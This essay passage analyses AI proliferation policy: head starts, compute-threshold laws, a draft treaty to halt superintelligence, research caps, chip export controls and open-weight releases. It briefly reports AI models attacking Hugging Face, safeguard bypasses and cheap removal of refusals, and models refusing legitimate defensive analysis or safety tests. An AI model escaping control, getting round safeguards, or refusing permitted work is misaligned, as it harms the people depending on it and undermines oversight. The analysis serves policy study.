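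Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both want the leader to turn a weakest-link problem into a best-effort one. They disagree about how dangerous a late system would be in a world that had prepared for it. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the claim that one such system would be enough to destroy the world, so somebody has to prevent anyone from building it. Someone who shares Karnofsky's hopes can reply that a late system would face patched computers, alert governments and safe AI systems stronger than itself. People would then only need to keep it from winning, which many modest measures might achieve together even if none would be enough alone.

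That reply is plausible if AI improves gradually and the safe systems stay well ahead. It is much weaker if a small lead in capability can quickly become an overwhelming one, or if attack is far easier than defence. In either case, a late developer could do irreversible damage with far fewer resources than the defenders have.

The Mythos head start gives the optimists a little support. A system its developer could still control found flaws faster than people could repair them, so AI can do valuable defensive work before it is powerful enough for a pivotal use. But this work did not stop anyone from building a comparable model, which is the test in point 7. It also tells us little about a contest with an AI system that hides its aims or resists being shut down, because GLM-5.3 was a tool that people controlled.

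A head start also protects only against actors who come later. If the leader's own system is the first to escape control, nobody has had time to prepare for it. The July attack on Hugging Face was a minor case of this, since the attackers were OpenAI's models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards treated its requests as potentially harmful, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from a developer months behind the leaders.

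## Can the number of actors be held down?

If the leading actors cannot protect everyone from later ones, governments can try to stop later ones from emerging. They can limit how much compute anyone uses for training, which chips companies can buy or rent, and which models developers publish. Some actors escape each limit, and most limits cover less every year unless governments keep tightening them.

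### Laws that count operations

The main laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. That developer must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's frontier AI law of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. In California, only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

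These laws don't stop anyone from training a model, but they make it easier to notice problems at the companies they cover, which is half of correction. Their compute thresholds stay fixed, however, while the compute needed for any given capability falls.

xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of g each year, a developer needs 5 × 10²⁶ / g^t after t years. At the slow historical rate of g = 3, that drops below 10²⁶ after about a year and a half, so by August 2026 a developer could have matched Grok 3 without crossing the line in California or New York. It drops below the EU's line after 3.6 years. With Epoch AI's best guess of g = 10, the two periods are about 8 months and 1.7 years.

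The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold. GPT-4 exceeds it, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scores far higher, does not. The European Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold, or change the threshold, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Regulators also have a reason to raise the threshold, since more models cross it every year and raising it would keep the workload manageable, but they would have to lower it to keep covering the same level of capability.

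Compute thresholds are weakest against people who modify a downloaded model. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to create it.

### A limit that comes down

One answer is a compute threshold that officials can lower as methods improve. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by four MIRI researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a more detailed draft. In their plan, the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress towards AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

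The table gives the draft's main limits. The last column shows how far each limit would have to fall to cover the same capability if compute needs fell threefold a year for three years.

| What the draft restricts | Limit at the start | Same coverage after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model at all | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| Further training of a model that already exists | 10²³ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP |
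| Training a model without approval | 10²² FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Keeping connected chips outside monitored sites | 16 H100s | 0.6 of an H100 |

The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so nobody could finish a banned run quickly on chips that inspectors don't know about. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in person any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.

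The draft has no timetable for lowering these limits. A technical body proposes changes, and its director can make an urgent one immediately. But an urgent change lapses after 30 days unless the coalition's executive council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. If they disagreed about whether a new method was dangerous, the looser limit would return.

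Lowering the limits would not work for long. After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit in the last row, and some years later so would ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden drops in the compute needed for training, since the Transformer alone cut it about sevenfold, equal to two years of ordinary progress.

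The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or undermine the monitoring. It exempts safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The draft describes this as practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

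That estimate is less reassuring in late 2026 than a year earlier. If AI agents can do part of the research, as Kimi K3 did when it improved its own team's kernels, a secret project needs fewer experts who might reveal it. Scher and colleagues accept that a model able to automate AI research would require controls on running models as well as on training them, and that the added controls would be more intrusive.

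Scher and colleagues face a similar problem with models that people have already downloaded. Their draft lets people keep using these models, because stopping them isn't feasible, and limits only how much further training they can do. This is why Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous system. For cyberattack, a halt may already be late, because anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since August.

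The number of countries taking part also matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft would therefore deny chips to countries that refuse to join, and allow members to disrupt a project that sanctions failed to stop.

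Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to carry out the plan, and that it would give up real benefits and create powers an authoritarian government could abuse. They think a halt might have to last for decades.

### Would a compute cap slow research?

A research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan, so it would help if a limit on compute could slow research by itself. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote the draft agreement, used the history of the field to test whether it could. The study started with two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the earlier models behind them.

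1. List the improvements to pre-training that these models used. There were 36.
2. Find the paper that introduced each improvement, add up the compute for all of its experiments, and record how fast its hardware was.
3. Count how many of the improvements researchers could still have developed under a given cap.

A cap of eight H100s, or a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of them. The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

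A cap on operations catches different research from a cap on hardware. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no computation, often because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be tested without training a whole model. But some needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, so a cap on hardware would have caught it even though a cap on operations would not.

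Barnett counted only published experiments. Failed attempts and later tests on larger models used more compute, so a real cap might have blocked more than half. But researchers with little compute would have used it more carefully. The study also leaves out post-training, which has produced many of the recent gains.

Counting improvements is also a poor way to measure progress, because a few matter far more than the rest. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the gain came from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Under the eight-H100 cap, researchers could have developed the Transformer but probably not Chinchilla scaling, which was discovered by training hundreds of models.

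Caps may work better in future, because the compute needed for each new improvement has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If current trends continue, the typical improvement in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a cap around that level might start to slow research.

Suppose a pause bans training above some compute limit, and a dangerous capability currently needs ten times that much. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed threefold a year, developers can reach the capability within the limit after 2.1 years. If a cap on research compute halves the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, the compute needed falls only 1.7-fold a year, and reaching the capability takes 4.2 years. A pause that limits only compute therefore delays the capability by a few years, which is useful but far short of the decades that Scher and colleagues envisage.

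Their draft also leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, twice the cap in Barnett's study. Under that draft, researchers could have made about half of the 36 improvements, or more, on unmonitored chips. Barnett thinks caps would need legal restrictions alongside them, but doesn't conclude that progress in methods is beyond control.

### Renting chips abroad

Governments already use export controls to limit access to compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

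A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule is intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

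The rule's limit is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s at 15,824 units each. A data centre of that size could repeat the training of gpt-oss-120b in a little under four months, and that time would fall each year as methods improved. The limit is a serious obstacle to training the next Kimi, but a much smaller one to matching a model from a year or two ago.

Export controls can also loosen. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removed a separate January 2025 control on exporting certain AI model weights, which the government had decided in May 2025 not to enforce.

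### Fewer actors, or later ones?

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The expectation is plausible, but the rule is too new for anyone to have seen its effects.

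If each release is an equal step forward, a capability one release away would arrive six months late, and a capability two releases away a year late. Moonshot would fall further behind the frontier with every release but would still eventually reach any fixed capability. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, which would also only delay them.

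Delaying new actors reduces how many there are at any given date. If the number doubles every year, for example, a six-month delay leaves about 30% fewer. But the number still doubles every year, so the delay gives defenders six more months without changing what they will eventually have to defend against.

Export controls also give developers a reason to find cheaper methods. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but The Business Times reports that it may not appear until 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Cheaper methods help everyone with few chips, including actors the controls weren't aimed at. Barnett also thinks that rival countries already have enough hardware for research on new methods, so export controls probably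 won't slow that research much.

Distillation is another way around the controls. A developer who trains on an American model's answers benefits from American chips without using them directly, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that this could make the chip restrictions less effective. But a person familiar with Z.ai's plans said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. This is the best evidence so far that blocking distillation can slow a developer that is trying to catch up, though it comes from a single anonymous source.

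The controls may have their largest effect on people who never train a model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A six-month delay to the next models from two or three developers, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, could hold back thousands of users, but only if nobody else publishes an equally strong model in the meantime.

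### Whether the rules cover open weights

An open release adds far more actors than cheaper training does, so a government that wanted to limit the number would probably start by restricting open releases. The rules of 2026 mostly do not restrict them.

In August, the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing models before release. Companies submit models voluntarily, and the tests cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Open-weight American models are exempt, though the government might review them later if their abilities improve sharply. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The government had still not published the framework by mid-October, so it was unclear which models it covered, as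 Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

The exemption for open models makes little sense as a way to limit access to dangerous abilities, because a company cannot withdraw an open model if the tests missed something.

In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry justified these controls partly by the risk of non-state groups obtaining the technology. But the ministry also wants to encourage open source. Developers who publish AI technology openly would get nearly automatic licences, and the controls would not apply to anything already public.

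It isn't clear whether a general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws would count as restricted technology. If it did, a company would need permission to install the model on a foreign customer's servers, but could publish it worldwide with little more than a form. The draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through its developer's own service, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. That exception is easier to defend because the developer keeps control of the weights.

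DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration at least lets the government know who intends to publish what, so it could become the basis for stricter rules. Chinese AI rules currently deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic misuse, according to Webster's comments in The Next Web.

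The EU comes closest to treating open and closed models alike. The AI Act excuses developers of free, open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers of open-weight models above that threshold have the same safety duties as developers of closed ones. These duties can at least make a developer test more carefully before release.

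### Holding back and building in

Without strict rules, developers decide what to publish. DeepSeek's new policy requires separate approvals for offering a model on its own service and for publishing its weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. This allows a staged release, in which the company first watches how people use a model it can still withdraw, then publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens.

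How much a release stage achieves depends on what people do during it. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 gave selected defenders a short head start. Offering a model only through a monitored service for a few months would reveal more about misuse and give software companies time to release fixes, but everyone would still get the model eventually.

A developer can also leave a dangerous ability out of the published version, as MiniMax did with M4. If the public model has the ability but was trained to refuse, users can probably undo the refusals with a little fine-tuning. Creating an ability the model never had is harder.

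Many open models don't even refuse harmful requests. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 cyberattack tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

The most promising way to keep an ability out of a model is to remove the relevant text before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had filtered text about dangerous biology. The models knew little about the subject but did about as well on other tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The best methods for removing knowledge after training withstand only several hundred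 steps.

That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker would need little compute to overcome it. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or less than a day on one H100. Finding the right text and knowing what to do with it is harder, and would stop many amateurs but probably not a well-funded laboratory. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that was given to them, for example through a search tool.

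Filtering training data also works better for removing knowledge than for removing skills. A developer can delete papers about dangerous viruses and still sell a good programming assistant. It is much harder to remove a model's ability to break into software without damaging its ability to write and repair software, which customers pay for.

### The case for publishing weights

Restricting open weights would also have drawbacks. DeepSeek argues that openness speeds up research and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Webster points out that open models now compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic on price, and that customers can adapt them and run them on their own machines. China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) argues that open weights keep AI from remaining in the hands of a few large companies. China Daily is a state newspaper and the argument benefits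 China's developers, but it has merit regardless of who makes it. Limiting the number of actors with a powerful technology leaves it to the few who already have it, and they might abuse it.

Scher and colleagues also take concentrated power seriously, estimating that between one and ten people would control a superintelligence if a private company built one under present conditions. They argue that nobody, including the leaders, should build one yet. This avoids the unfairness of a ban that binds only latecomers and lets the leaders continue.

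Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack by OpenAI's models in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders.

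Closed models have weak safeguards too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix these weaknesses for every user.

Papadatos has the better argument about new dangerous abilities, and Delangue about almost everything else. Open models could support most of the same competition and independent research without being the best in the world at cyberattack. Developers could give known defenders and researchers special access to a closed model that refuses less often. This would have solved Hugging Face's problem, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software is much less likely to get that access.

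Hedlin proposes that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority, since the alternative is leaving their development to China. A good American model with filtered training data could draw ordinary users away from less safe models, but attackers would still choose the more dangerous ones.

Once GLM-5.3 is available, holding back a second model that is equally good at cyberattack would prevent little harm and still deprive people of the second model's benefits. A restriction therefore has to apply before the first model with that level of ability is released, and it has to cover every developer able to make one. Neither the American framework nor the Chinese draft does both.
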